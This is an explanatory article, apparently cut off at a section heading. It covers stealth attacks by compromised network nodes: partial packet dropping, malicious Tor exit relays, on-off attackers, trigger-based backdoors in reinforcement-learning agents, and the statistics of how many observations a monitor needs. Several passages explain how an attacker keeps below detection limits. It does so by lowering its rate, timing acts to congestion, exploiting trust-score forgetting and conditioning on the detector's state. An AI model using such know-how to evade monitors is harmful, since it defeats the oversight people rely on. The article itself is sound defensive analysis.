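# Stealth attacks by compromised nodes: why rare malicious behaviour escapes detection, and how learned control policies can allow for it

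## What a stealth attack by a compromised node is

A node is one part of a larger system, such as a router in a communication network, a sensor or controller in a power grid, or a software agent that handles one step of a longer job. It is compromised when an adversary controls it, either permanently or at times. Some adversaries break into existing nodes. *Detecting Malicious Packet Losses* (Mizrak, Savage and Marzullo, 2009) reports that attackers have gained control of thousands of Internet routers through weak passwords and social engineering. Other adversaries set up their own node and offer it to a network that accepts volunteers, which has the same effect on the people who depend on the node.

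In a stealth attack, a compromised node behaves correctly most of the time and maliciously only occasionally, so its record looks like that of an honest node with ordinary faults. This is an old problem in network security. It also matters for machine learning, because engineers can have a network run by a learned control policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that is learned from experience rather than written by hand. If attacks are rare in that experience, the policy will tend to treat the compromised node as a good one.

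The attack rate, q, is the fraction of a node's uses in which it acts maliciously. The ordinary failure rate, p, is the fraction of uses that fail with no attack. A monitor is any procedure that watches behaviour and raises an alarm. Flagging an honest node is a false alarm, and failing to flag a compromised one is a miss.

An accidental fault and an attack can look identical from outside, but their timing is determined differently. A congested router drops whichever packet arrives when its buffer is full, while an attacker can drop the packet whose loss does the most harm, so two nodes with the same failure count may do very different amounts of damage. An attack that runs all the time (q at or near 1) does the most damage per hour but is usually detected quickly. A stealth attacker gives up most of that hourly damage to stay in the network longer, and may recover some of it by choosing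 when to act.

Whether an attack is stealthy depends on the monitor as well as the attacker, since a monitor that records more may detect a difference that a cruder one misses. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) defines stealth formally for an attacker who alters a controller's commands on their way to the system. The attack is "ε-stealthy" if the relative entropy between the system's behaviour under the altered commands and its behaviour under the original ones averages at most ε per step. Relative entropy measures how distinguishable two probability distributions are per observation. When it is zero, no number of observations can distinguish them. The definition does not limit how much harm the attack can do.

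### Dropping all packets, and dropping some

In the simplest case, the packet-drop attack, a compromised router discards packets that it should forward towards their destination. If it discards every packet, operators find out fairly quickly, because common tools such as traceroute, which maps the path that packets take, show where the traffic stops. Neighbouring routers remove the compromised router from their forwarding tables and send traffic around it, so the attacker has no more packets to drop.

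Partial dropping is much harder to identify as an attack because honest routers drop packets too. Their buffers overflow when traffic is heavy, and TCP, the protocol behind most Internet connections, normally causes such losses while finding out how fast it can send. Mizrak and colleagues point out that an altered packet is clear evidence of tampering, whereas a missing packet could be due to an attacker or to congestion.

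Operators have traditionally used a fixed threshold, assuming malice if more than a set number of packets go missing in some interval. Mizrak and colleagues call this method fundamentally flawed because, to avoid false alarms, the threshold has to be above the largest loss that congestion alone can produce. Any compromised router can then drop that many packets without setting off the alarm. Suppose congestion causes the loss of up to 200 packets in a bad minute and almost none in a quiet one. With the threshold at 200, the attacker can drop close to 200 packets in every quiet minute without being detected.

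An attacker can do disproportionate harm by dropping only a few well-chosen packets, such as one victim's SYN packets. A SYN packet opens a TCP connection, and a sender that gets no answer to it typically waits three seconds or more before trying again.

The same contrast appears in distributed computing. *Random Walk Learning and the Pac-Man Attack* (2025) studies networks in which each node does some work on a computation and passes the result to a randomly chosen neighbour. A malicious node drops computations that reach it. If it drops all of them, none ever leaves the node, which reveals the attack over a long enough period, but if it drops each with some probability below 1, it forwards enough to look normal. The node can also respond correctly to every network-level check, including timeouts and retransmissions, so checking that it is alive and responding does not expose it.

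### Four patterns of rare misbehaviour

Attackers can keep the attack rate low in several ways, and they leave different traces.

The simplest method is to misbehave in a random fraction of uses, as the swallowing node does. The attack then follows no timetable that a defender could discover and singles out no victim who might complain. There is also a theoretical reason to randomise. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* models an attacker that maximises its own gain subject to a limit on detectability. In that model, the attacker usually does better by randomising than by following a deterministic rule.

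An on-off attacker alternates between behaving normally and misbehaving. A router that drops 10% of its packets for one hour a day and none in the other 23 has an overall attack rate of about 0.4%, assuming steady traffic. A monitor that averages over the day measures 0.4%, while one that happens to sample the attack hour measures 10%. Normal behaviour between attacks also restores any trust score the node lost during them. Attackers can time the attacks to match the victim's timers. For example, a short burst of losses that recurs each time TCP resends can keep a connection nearly stalled, although the average rate of interference stays low.

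A third kind of attacker targets only certain victims or messages and handles all other traffic normally. The node's aggregate record is then excellent, and also accurate. Detecting the attack requires examining the victim's traffic separately, which is possible only if someone knows or guesses who the victim is.

In the last pattern, the node behaves well until a trigger occurs, which can be a particular input or situation. *SleeperNets* (2024) studies this in agents that learn by trial and error. The attacker corrupts part of the agent's training so that it takes an action the attacker has chosen whenever the trigger is present. To be stealthy, the agent must still behave optimally when the trigger is absent, which is difficult to achieve with crude methods. One proof in the paper uses a task in which the attacker gives the agent a fixed bonus for obeying the trigger. The agent learns to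 take a longer route than it should because that route offers one more chance of the bonus, and the detour would show up in ordinary testing. A trigger can also be the state of the monitor. In the robot simulations of *Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the strategies depend on whether the intrusion detector has already registered an anomaly.

Nothing stops an attacker from combining these, and the best-documented real case does combine two of them.

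### Malicious relays in the Tor network

Tor is an anonymity network that sends a user's traffic through three relays run by volunteers. The last one, the exit relay, passes the traffic to the open Internet, and its operator can read or alter anything that isn't encrypted end to end. Tor had nearly 1,000 exit relays at the start of 2014.

Winter, Köwer and colleagues (2014), in *Spoiled Onions*, probed all Tor exit relays over several months. One of their tools connected through each relay to decoy destinations whose correct response the researchers already knew. Another sent about 54,000 unique made-up logins through the relays to bait servers and checked whether anyone later used them. Together, the tools found 65 malicious or misconfigured relays.

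According to the paper's table, ten of those 65 were faults or side effects. Four relays used a DNS service (the Internet's address book) that filters certain sites, four sat behind national censorship, and two ran anti-virus software that broke into encrypted mail sessions. The first eight interfered only with particular destinations, and there was no sign that their operators meant harm. So selective interference alone does not establish an attack, though it is suspicious.

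Twenty other relays, all but one of them in Russia, presented forged versions of the certificates that identify secure sites and servers. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker poses as the destination. All the forged certificates traced back to the same root certificate, so the researchers concluded that one person or group was behind them. When they re-ran their scans to confirm the attacks, the attacks often did not appear. They then made 50 connections through each relay and found that many relays attacked only some of them. The paper's text gives the share attacked as 12% to 68%, but its table lists two relays at about 80% and 86%.

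These attack rates are high compared with those discussed below, but a single probe of the 12% relay would still miss the attack 88% of the time. Winter and colleagues are not sure why the relays sampled connections, but suggest that sampling may delay discovery while reducing the number of victims. The dates weakly support this. *Spoiled Onions* (Winter and Lindskog, 2014), the technical report that preceded the joint paper, lists four relays from the same group that did not sample. They were discovered 0, 0, 1 and 12 days after set-up. For the nine sampling relays that appeared after the scans began, the median time to discovery was five days and the longest was 21. However, there were few relays in either group, and the one that lasted 21 days attacked 86% of connections, so the timing of the scans probably explains part of the difference.

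The sampling was also badly designed. When a user clicks past the browser's warning about a suspect certificate, the browser fetches the certificate again, and the relays treated this as a new connection and sampled again. The attack succeeded only if both connections were selected, which happened 25% of the time at a sampling rate of 50% and about 1.4% of the time at a rate of 12%.

At some point the same relays began targeting particular destinations. The researchers could trigger attacks by connecting to facebook.com, but not by repeatedly connecting to other popular sites, including the Russian services mail.ru and vk.com. They could not rule out other targets among the sites they had not tried. They doubted that this selectivity did much to hide the attacks, because social networking is popular over Tor. They thought it unlikely, but could not entirely rule out, that an Internet provider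 beyond the relays was doing the tampering.

A later case is a clearer example of destination targeting. The Tor Project's *Tor security advisory* of 2020 describes a group of exit relays that left almost all traffic alone but intercepted connections to a small number of cryptocurrency sites, blocking the switch from the unencrypted to the encrypted version of the page. According to a researcher quoted by SecurityWeek, the attackers replaced bitcoin addresses in the traffic to redirect payments to their own wallets. The first group held about 23% of Tor's exit capacity. After the Tor Project removed it, a second group appeared with about 19%. Malicious behaviour can evidently be rare even when the attacker controls a large part of a network, because it affects almost none of the connections.

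Winter and colleagues point out that in such cases scanning cannot expand without limit to catch an attack that the attacker can make as small as it likes. To cover rarely visited sites, they would have had to probe millions of them, and to do so repeatedly because of the sampling.

Even so, the Tor researchers needed to catch the relay only once, because a forged certificate is close to proof of an attack. Packet dropping is harder to detect. A single dropped packet proves nothing, so detection has to rely on the number of packets dropped. The example at the end of this section involves this harder problem.

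### How a controller learns from experience

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves its choices by trial and error. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, explain why it is attractive for defending networks. Precise models of such systems are often unavailable, and the attacker's influence makes them even harder to specify, but a learner can work from the current situation and the cost it incurs at each step. However, it needs a lot of training data, which is a problem when the events of interest are rare.

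The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. As Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, set it out, it has four parts:

- a set of states s, the situations the system can be in;
- a set of actions a;
- a reward R(s, a), the immediate gain from taking action a in state s, with costs as negative rewards;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

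"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the learner's estimate of the total future reward of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. Rewards further off usually count for less: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies them once for every step of delay. Q-learning, one of the classic methods, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step. If the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the update is

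Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the temporal-difference error: the gap between the old estimate and the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves to close that gap.

The maximum in the formula is the value of the next state if the learner chooses the next action and chooses the best one. If an adversary may be in control at that point, this estimate is too optimistic.

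A learner that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never correct its mistaken estimates of other actions, so it has to explore. A common rule, epsilon-greedy exploration, is to take a random action with a small fixed probability and the action with the highest Q-value the rest of the time. Klima and colleagues set that probability at 10% in their experiments.

### The two-route example

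A sender makes many deliveries and can use either of two routes. Route A costs 5 per delivery and route B costs 8. On both routes, 2% of deliveries fail for ordinary reasons and are resent, and the prices include the resends. An adversary controls a relay on route A. The relay causes one further failure in every 1,000 deliveries, timed so that each one costs the sender 1,000 on top of the price, much as losing a SYN packet does more harm than losing most other packets. In the notation above, p = 0.02 on both routes and q = 0.001 on A.

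| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per delivery, resends included | 5 | 8 |
| Ordinary failures per 1,000 deliveries | 20 | 20 |
| Failures caused by the relay per 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Failures the monitor counts per 1,000 | 21 | 20 |
| Average cost per delivery | 6 | 8 |

(The counts are long-run averages; any particular thousand deliveries will scatter around them.)

The monitor records only success or failure, so it has to distinguish 21 from 20. If it also recorded the size of each loss, it would detect a loss of 1,000 immediately, even if it could not distinguish sabotage from bad luck.

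The sender's learning algorithm receives the costs as negative rewards. The problem has one state and two actions, and if each delivery is treated as a separate episode, there is no next state to value. Suppose that after a long run without attacks the estimates are Q(A) = −5 and Q(B) = −8, and that the learning rate is 0.1. When the relay then attacks, the reward is −1,005, the temporal-difference error is −1,000, and Q(A) falls to −105. The sender switches to B and will return to A only through exploration. The true average for A is −6, so the estimate was too high by 1 before the attack and is too low by 99 after it.

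On average cost alone, the sender should stay on route A even with the attacker present. The two routes have the same average cost when the attack rate is 3 in 1,000. Below that rate, the only reason to choose the route that costs 8 is to avoid a single loss of 1,000, which only some senders can absorb.

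## How many observations it takes to detect a rare attacker

In the two-route example, a thousand deliveries are far too few for the monitor to distinguish 21 failures from 20, because the count varies by more than one by chance alone. The number of deliveries it needs depends on how many extra failures the attacker causes relative to this chance variation.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose for now that the monitor knows the ordinary failure rate p exactly and that deliveries fail independently. Over n deliveries, an honest route produces np failures on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a chance variation) of √(np(1 − p)). A route with a compromised relay produces n(p + q) failures on average, which is nq more. Its standard deviation is almost the same as long as q is small compared with p.

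The monitor raises an alarm when the count passes a threshold. To limit false alarms, the threshold has to lie some number of standard deviations, z₁, above the honest average. To limit misses, the compromised average has to lie a further z₂ standard deviations above the threshold. Both numbers come from the bell curve: 1.645 standard deviations leave 5% of cases in one tail, and 2.326 leave 1%. The attacker's nq extra failures must therefore cover both distances:

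nq = (z₁ + z₂) √(np(1 − p))

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² p(1 − p) / q²

With false alarms and misses at 5% each, (z₁ + z₂)² is 3.29², or about 10.8. For p = 2% and q = 0.1%, n is about 212,000 deliveries. Over that many deliveries, an honest route averages 4,240 failures and the compromised route averages 4,452. The threshold is halfway between them, at 4,346. By then the relay has acted maliciously about 212 times, for a total loss to the sender of about 212,000.

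The table shows how slowly the evidence builds up. The last column is the chance that a single count taken at that point flags the relay, using a threshold that allows 5% false alarms.

| Deliveries | Extra failures caused by the relay | Standard deviation of the count | Chance of flagging the relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.4 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 14 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 44 | 73% |
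| 212,000 | 212 | 64 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 140 | nearly 100% |

Reducing both error rates to 1% doubles the number of deliveries needed, to about 424,000. Allowing for the slightly larger scatter on the compromised route adds only about 5,000 to the original figure.

The attack rate has a much larger effect because it is squared in the formula. At q = 0.01%, detection takes about 21 million deliveries, during which the relay commits about 2,100 malicious acts. So an attacker that acts a tenth as often goes undetected for a hundred times as many deliveries and does ten times as much total damage. The damage per delivery is still ten times lower, which may be what the sender cares about.

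If there were no ordinary failures, the first failure would prove an attack and the monitor would only have to wait for it. The chance that the relay has not yet acted after n deliveries is (1 − q)ⁿ. At q = 0.1% this falls to 5% after about 3,000 deliveries, in which the relay acts about three times. At q = 0.01% the wait is 30,000 deliveries, but the number of acts is still about three. (The same arithmetic limits how much a clean test run can prove.)

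Ordinary noise therefore hides the attacker. Rarity alone delays detection only in proportion to how rare the attacks are. Reducing ordinary failures from 2% to 0.2% would cut the number of deliveries needed to detect the original relay to about 27,000, even if the engineer knew nothing about the attacker.

The formula is optimistic in two respects. First, monitors rarely know p exactly. If the monitor estimates it from an equal number of deliveries on route B, both counts vary by chance, and it needs about 424,000 deliveries on each route. Second, even this figure assumes that the two routes would fail equally often if both were honest. If honest routes vary between 1.9% and 2.1%, a relay that adds 0.1 percentage points can stay within the normal range, and no number of deliveries will expose it, because a longer record measures the route's failure rate more precisely without identifying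 the cause.

Second, real failures cluster. A congested router drops several packets in a row, which makes the count vary more. If ordinary failures came in batches of five, the monitor would need about five times as many deliveries, or just over a million.

The formula also assumes that the monitor tests the count once, at a time fixed in advance. Sequential tests, which update after every delivery, can often stop sooner.

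### Relative entropy and the best possible test

A more sophisticated monitor might seem able to extract more from the same record than a simple count does. Relative entropy shows how little room there is for that. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The logarithm measures how strongly one outcome favours P over Q, and the sum averages this over the outcomes that P produces. In the example, a failure is 1.05 times as likely on the compromised route as on an honest one, so each failure adds ln 1.05, or about 0.049, to the evidence for an attack. Each success subtracts about 0.00102. Successes are so much more common that the two nearly cancel, and on the compromised route the evidence grows by only about 0.000025 per delivery on average. (Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, but here both directions give about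 0.000025.)

The relative entropies of independent observations add up, so n deliveries have a total relative entropy of nD. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses two standard results that relate this total to the errors of the best possible test. One is the Chernoff–Stein lemma. If the false-alarm rate stays below a fixed level, the lowest achievable miss rate shrinks roughly as e^(−nD) for large n, where D is the relative entropy from the honest distribution to the compromised one.

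The other result holds for any n. If α is the false-alarm probability and β the miss probability, every test satisfies

α + β ≥ 1 − √(nD/2)

A monitor that ignores the data and flags relays at random has α + β = 1. After 10,000 deliveries in the example, the bound is about 0.65, so even the best test is not far from guessing. The bound applies equally to a neural network trained on the record and to a simple count. To do better, a monitor needs more deliveries or a record that differs more between the two cases.

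The sample-size formula can be written in terms of relative entropy. When q is small compared with p, the relative entropy per observation, D, is approximately q²/(2p(1 − p)), so n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)²/(2D). When both error rates are 5%, detection requires a total relative entropy, nD, of about 5.4, however the monitor collects it.

Without ordinary failures, D from honest to compromised is ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 per delivery, which is 40 times its value with them. The miss rate e^(−0.001n) then reaches 5% at about 3,000 deliveries, as before. D from compromised to honest is infinite, because the compromised route produces an outcome that an honest one never produces. Recording loss sizes would have the same effect in the original example.

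Because D grows roughly with the square of the attack rate, an attack spread evenly over time is harder to detect than a burst with the same number of acts. The router in the earlier example drops 10% of its packets for one hour a day. If 2% of packets are lost anyway and the attack hour is known, this burst carries about twelve times as much relative entropy per day as the same drops spread evenly. If the hour is unknown, the monitor has to examine all 24, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

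### The square-root law of covert communication

A monitor that knows p and keeps the whole record will eventually detect an attacker with a fixed attack rate. The extra failures the attacker causes grow in proportion to n, while random variation in the number of failures grows only as √n. To stay hidden, the attacker has to lower its attack rate as n grows, and research on covert communication shows by how much.

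Bash and colleagues studied a sender who transmits to a receiver over a noisy radio channel while a warden listens. The warden is trying to detect whether the sender is transmitting, not to read the message. ("AWGN" in the paper's title means additive white Gaussian noise, the standard model of random noise in a receiver.) The sender hides by transmitting at very low power.

They proved that in n uses of the channel the sender can reliably deliver a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping the warden's α + β above 1 − ε, for any ε > 0 the sender chooses. To do this, the sender has to share a secret with the receiver and know a lower bound on the warden's noise. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases either the warden can detect the sender with near certainty by measuring average power, or the receiver cannot decode the message reliably.

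The square root comes from the same quadratic behaviour of relative entropy. A weak signal of power x adds relative entropy proportional to x² per channel use, so the total over n uses is proportional to nx². To keep that total below a fixed limit, x must shrink as 1/√n, so the total power sent, nx, grows as √n.

For the two-route example, the first equation in this section gives the corresponding number of malicious acts, (z₁ + z₂)√(np(1 − p)), as about 460 in a million deliveries and about 4,600 in 100 million. So the attacker can commit ten times as many acts, but it has to reduce its attack rate from 0.046% to 0.0046%.

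If the attacker commits 460 malicious acts, a monitor with 5% errors catches it 95% of the time. The same monitor flags an attacker that limits itself to 46 acts in a million deliveries only about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest relay.

The limit applies to the whole record. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) points out that a covert sender cannot keep reusing its code, because each repetition makes detection more likely. An attacker faces the same restriction if the monitor keeps its earlier observations. If the monitor instead starts a fresh count every 10,000 deliveries, each count has only an 18% chance of flagging the original relay (second row of the table). Unless the operator tracks how often the alarms recur, that relay does not need to misbehave less often over time.

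### When the law applies to compromised nodes

The theorems limit how many bits a sender can deliver, which doesn't apply to a saboteur with no message to send. An intermediate step does apply, because it limits how often the sender can depart from silence. Wang and colleagues derive this limit for channels with a finite set of symbols, one of which means "off". The fraction of uses in which the sender can transmit any other symbol falls as 1/√n, and they give the constant. If "off" stands for honest forwarding and every other symbol stands for certain failure, their expression gives the same figure of 460 at a relative-entropy limit of 5.4.

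Steganography, the practice of hiding messages in ordinary files, is an even closer parallel. Bash and colleagues cite a result that someone can safely alter on the order of √n symbols in a file of n symbols. This result limits the number of hidden acts rather than the number of bits.

A saboteur has an easier task than a covert sender because it has no receiver. It needs private randomness to choose its acts, but no shared secret. It can also benefit from more noise than a sender can. On a channel that flips bits at random, Wang and colleagues found that a sender can hide the most information when about 8% of bits are flipped. With fewer flips the sender is easier to detect, and with more the receiver has trouble reading the message. A saboteur has no message to deliver, so further noise only makes it harder to detect.

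The transfer requires the attacker's choices to be unrelated to anything the monitor can see. The relay on route A violates this if the monitor can identify the deliveries whose failure would do the most harm. If these are one delivery in 100 and all the attacks fall on them, the attack rate among them is 10%. A monitor that counts them separately then needs only about 63 of them, or about 6,300 deliveries overall, which include six malicious acts. Otherwise it would need 212,000 deliveries and 212 acts. Choosing when to act makes each act more harmful, but it can also sharply reduce the number that stay hidden.

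To stay hidden, a malicious act must also produce an outcome that sometimes occurs without an attack. If the outcome never otherwise occurs, the attacker can't safely hide even one such act. Wang and colleagues exclude from their analysis any symbol that produces such an outcome, because using it even occasionally makes the relative entropy infinite.

The law can also fail in the attacker's favour. Wang and colleagues show that if a sender can combine its active symbols so that the output exactly matches that of silence, the amount of hidden communication grows in proportion to n. A relay operator might achieve something similar by running more reliable equipment than everyone else. If relays normally fail on 2% of deliveries and this one fails on only 1.9%, the operator can sabotage another 0.1% and still match the normal rate. A monitor that records only success or failure cannot detect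 this, however long it continues. This is a particular concern in volunteer networks, where the attacker may have built the node.

Uncertainty about the noise has a similar effect. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) proves its version of the law for a warden that knows how much noise to expect, and explicitly excludes fixed uncertainty about the noise level. It also lists earlier work in which jamming or uncertain channel conditions let a sender transmit covertly at constant power, and in some cases at a constant rate. The monitor is in this position if it has only a range, 1.9% to 2.1%, for how often honest routes fail. Hiding the timing also helps the sender, though less. If the sender secretly picks one of T time slots, the earlier work gives a limit of order √(n log T) or n, whichever is smaller, instead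 of √n.

Ahmadi and colleagues mainly study a well-informed warden that uses everything it knows to predict and subtract the public traffic before looking for a hidden signal. The law still holds, but the amount the sender can hide depends on the noise left after the subtraction.

A monitor can do something similar with congestion. Suppose one delivery in ten meets congestion and 15.5% of those fail, while only 0.5% of the others fail, so the overall rate is still 2%. A monitor that knows which deliveries met congestion can give more weight to failures that happen without it. It then needs only about 60,000 deliveries to detect a relay that attacks 0.1% of deliveries in both conditions.

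However, a relay that also knows about the congestion can attack mainly when the route is busy. It does best by attacking about 0.75% of deliveries during congestion and 0.03% otherwise, which keeps the average at 0.1% and raises the number of observations needed to about 190,000, almost back to the original 212,000. Ahmadi and colleagues find the same pattern for radio signals, where the best strategy is to give the hidden signal more power wherever the warden's remaining noise is greater. So predicting ordinary failures helps a great deal if the attacker ignores them, but much less if it can predict them too.

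### How often a flagged relay is guilty

A test that misclassifies 5% of compromised relays and 5% of honest ones can still flag mostly honest relays. If one relay in 1,000 is compromised, a network of 10,000 relays contains 10 compromised ones and 9,990 honest ones. After 212,000 deliveries through each relay, the monitor flags an average of 9.5 compromised relays and about 500 honest ones. Only about 2% of the flagged relays (9.5 out of 509) are therefore compromised.

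The error rates alone do not show this because they assume that we already know whether a relay is honest or compromised. An operator who sees an alarm has to work out how likely the relay is to be compromised, which also depends on how common compromised relays are. Much of the theory adds the two error rates together, which treats a relay as equally likely to be honest or compromised. Wang and colleagues call that assumption clearly unrealistic in practice.

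Bash and colleagues extend their bound to unequal odds and show that knowing the odds helps the warden, but the square-root law still holds. Their extension also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor. A monitor that never flags anyone is wrong about one relay in 1,000 and the 5% monitor is wrong about 50, but only the 5% monitor ever finds an attacker.

For half of the flagged relays to be compromised, the operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. With the miss rate still at 5%, this takes about 440,000 deliveries per relay, roughly twice the original number. The required number rises slowly because z₁ grows slowly as the false-alarm rate falls.

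Retesting only the flagged relays, using new deliveries, often takes fewer observations. A second test with the same error rates leaves about 9 compromised relays and 25 honest ones, so about 27% of the relays flagged twice are compromised. A third test raises this to about 87%. This works only if the false alarms were due to chance. An honest relay with a poor connection and a true failure rate of 2.1% will be flagged in each test as often as the attacker.

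### Attacks on a controller's actions

A controller makes a series of decisions, and each affects the situation in which it makes the next one. The definition of an ε-stealthy attack in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* extends relative entropy to this setting. The attacker sees the system's state and the controller's chosen action before replacing that action, while the controller sees only the state that follows. The paper calls the average relative entropy per step, which the definition limits to ε, the information rate:

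I(π, φ) = average of D( P^φ(· | s, a) ‖ P(· | s, a) )

Here π is the controller's policy and φ is the attacker's. P(· | s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s without an attack, and P^φ is the distribution when the attacker may have replaced the action. The average is over the states that occur under attack and the actions the controller chooses in them.

If a monitor raises a false alarm at most once every T steps on average, then for large T the worst-case average delay between the start of an attack and the alarm is at least about ln(T)/I, where I is the information rate. A well-known sequential test comes close to this limit. Halving the information rate doubles the limit. For an attack with I = 0.21 and one false alarm every 10,000 steps, the limit is about 44 steps.

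That value of I comes from the paper's simulation of a warehouse, which holds up to 35 items and faces random demand averaging six per round. The attacker changes the controller's orders. One version could change an order by at most three items, while another had to keep a measure of its information rate below 0.21. Both did similar damage, but the second took roughly three times as long to detect. Limiting the size of each change, as much earlier work did, is therefore a poor way to make an attack stealthy. Neither attack was rare by the standards of the two-route example, however, since an information rate of 0.21 is more than 8,000 times that of the relay.

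The controller's policy affects detectability only by determining which states and actions occur. Once the state and chosen action are known, the evidence in the next state depends on the attack and the system, not on how likely the policy was to choose that action. A policy that keeps the system where outcomes are predictable makes attacks easier to detect, because less random variation masks them. If the controller can also observe rewards that depend on the action actually carried out, those rewards provide further evidence.

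*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* proposes a way to compare policies. A linear program searches for the attack that is hardest to detect for a given amount of damage, measured by how far the attack reduces the controller's average reward. A designer could run it for several candidate policies and choose one under which harmful attacks are easier to detect. The paper does not test this on competing policies, so it is unclear how much difference the choice makes in practice. The method also requires the system's transition probabilities, which the operator of a learned controller may not have.

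The program also overestimates how detectable rare attacks are. To keep the calculation tractable, it minimises an upper bound on the information rate instead of the rate itself. The bound averages how conspicuous each replaced action would be on its own, ignoring how the normal behaviour around a rare act helps to hide it. The bound therefore shrinks in proportion to the attack rate, while the true information rate shrinks with the square of the attack rate.

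For the relay on route A, the bound is about 0.004 per delivery, while the true information rate is about 0.000025. A designer who used the bound as the true rate would expect to detect the relay about 160 times sooner than is possible. The designer can reduce this error by calculating the true rate for the attack the program returns, but another attack that does the same damage might be even harder to detect.

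## Choosing a monitor and locating the node

Every monitor faces the sample-size limit, but monitors differ in what they record, how long they keep it, and whether the attacker can tell when it is being checked. The operator also has to work out which node to remove, and cannot do that from a count of failures over a whole route.

| Monitor | What it needs | What it misses | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
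| Trust score | A record of good and bad outcomes for each node | Rare attacks, and bursts followed by good behaviour | The score repeatedly dips and recovers |
| Running total (CUSUM) | The ordinary failure rate and the size of rise to look for | Rises much smaller than that size | Honest routes set off alarms because the assumed failure rate is too low |
| Hidden probes | Two honest endpoints that share a key | Which node on the path is responsible | Users report losses that the probes do not register |
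| Fault localisation | Overlapping paths, or keys at every node | Which end of a faulty link is to blame | Losses continue after the operator replaces a suspect |
| Prediction of other agents' actions | Agents whose policies have stopped changing | Harmful actions that look normal | Honest agents score badly after a policy update |
| Averaged temporal-difference errors | Accurate Q-values learned without an attack | Attacks too rare to stand out from errors in the Q-values | A deliberately injected fault raises no alarm |

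### Trust scores

A trust score sums up a node's past behaviour in one number. Trust scores are common in wireless sensor networks, where small battery-powered devices relay each other's readings and can often overhear whether a neighbour passes a packet on. Irissappane, Zhang and colleagues, in *Secure Routing in Wireless Sensor Networks via POMDPs*, describe an earlier system that feeds these observations into a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. If every probability is equally plausible at the start, the estimated chance that the node behaves well next time is

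(good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

A new node scores 1/2. In the two-route example, an honest relay has on average 200 failures in 10,000 deliveries and scores 9,801/10,002, or about 0.980. The compromised relay has on average 210 failures and scores about 0.979. Chance moves either score by about 0.0014, which is more than the gap of about 0.001 between them, so the two relays are often ranked in the wrong order.

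A score based on a node's whole history also responds slowly when the node changes. After 100,000 deliveries with the usual 2% of failures, a relay could sabotage the next 1,000 and its score would fall only from 0.98 to 0.97. Designers therefore give older outcomes less weight, for example by multiplying both counts by 0.99 before adding each new outcome. The score then reflects roughly the last 100 uses.

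An on-off attacker exploits forgetting. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, an honest relay scores about 0.97. If the operator excludes any relay that scores below 0.9, a relay can sabotage seven deliveries in a row and stay above the threshold, at about 0.905. If it then behaves normally for 300 deliveries, its score climbs back to 0.967 and it can start again. This cycle more than doubles its failure rate without taking its score below the threshold, as long as its ordinary failures stay near their average. A count of all past deliveries, without forgetting, would detect this relay in about 600 deliveries.

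One remedy is to forget bad behaviour more slowly than good, so that trust recovers slowly. If the forgetting factor is 0.999 for failures and stays at 0.99 for successes, an honest relay scores about 0.83. The on-off relay stays between about 0.66 and 0.71, even just before its next burst, so a threshold between 0.71 and 0.83 would catch it. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* proposes another remedy, called O2Trust, which penalises a node's trust value more heavily if the node has a history of misbehaviour.

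Both remedies also penalize unlucky honest nodes, because seven packets lost to congestion look the same as seven lost to sabotage. Neither helps much against a node that attacks rarely but steadily. Under the slow-recovery rule, the relay that attacks one delivery in 1,000 scores about 0.007 lower than an honest one, but an honest relay's score varies by about 0.02 through chance.

A monitor can get more data by asking other nodes for their observations. Twenty neighbours that each send 10,600 deliveries through a relay together have the 212,000 needed to detect the attack in the two-route example. However, some neighbours may lie. If one of the twenty reports a failure rate of 4% when it saw 2%, the pooled rate for an honest relay rises from 2% to 2.1%, the same as for the compromised one. A neighbour that reports no failures can similarly hide the compromised relay.

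Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *Attacks on trust evaluation in distributed networks*, treat the trust system itself as a target and develop defences for it. Irissappane and colleagues model several kinds of false rater, including nodes that are honest at first and lie later, and groups that form a majority and promote each other. Each node keeps a separate estimate of how truthful each neighbour is and decides whether asking for another opinion is worth the battery power. The model deducts 10 points for asking, awards 150 for choosing a fit neighbour and deducts 200 for choosing an unfit one. It classes each neighbour's routing behaviour as forwarding or dropping, and its on-off attacker drops every packet while active. This attacker is much easier to detect than a relay that forwards 99.9% of the packets it could sabotage.

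Some learned routing policies also use trust scores. Hajar, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri (2023), in *3R*, found only two earlier schemes that combined a trust system with Q-learning, and say that neither had been thoroughly evaluated against on-off attacks. Their own protocol, for medical sensors, penalises routes that look untrustworthy, and their evaluation of it includes on-off attacks.

### Running totals that accumulate small deviations

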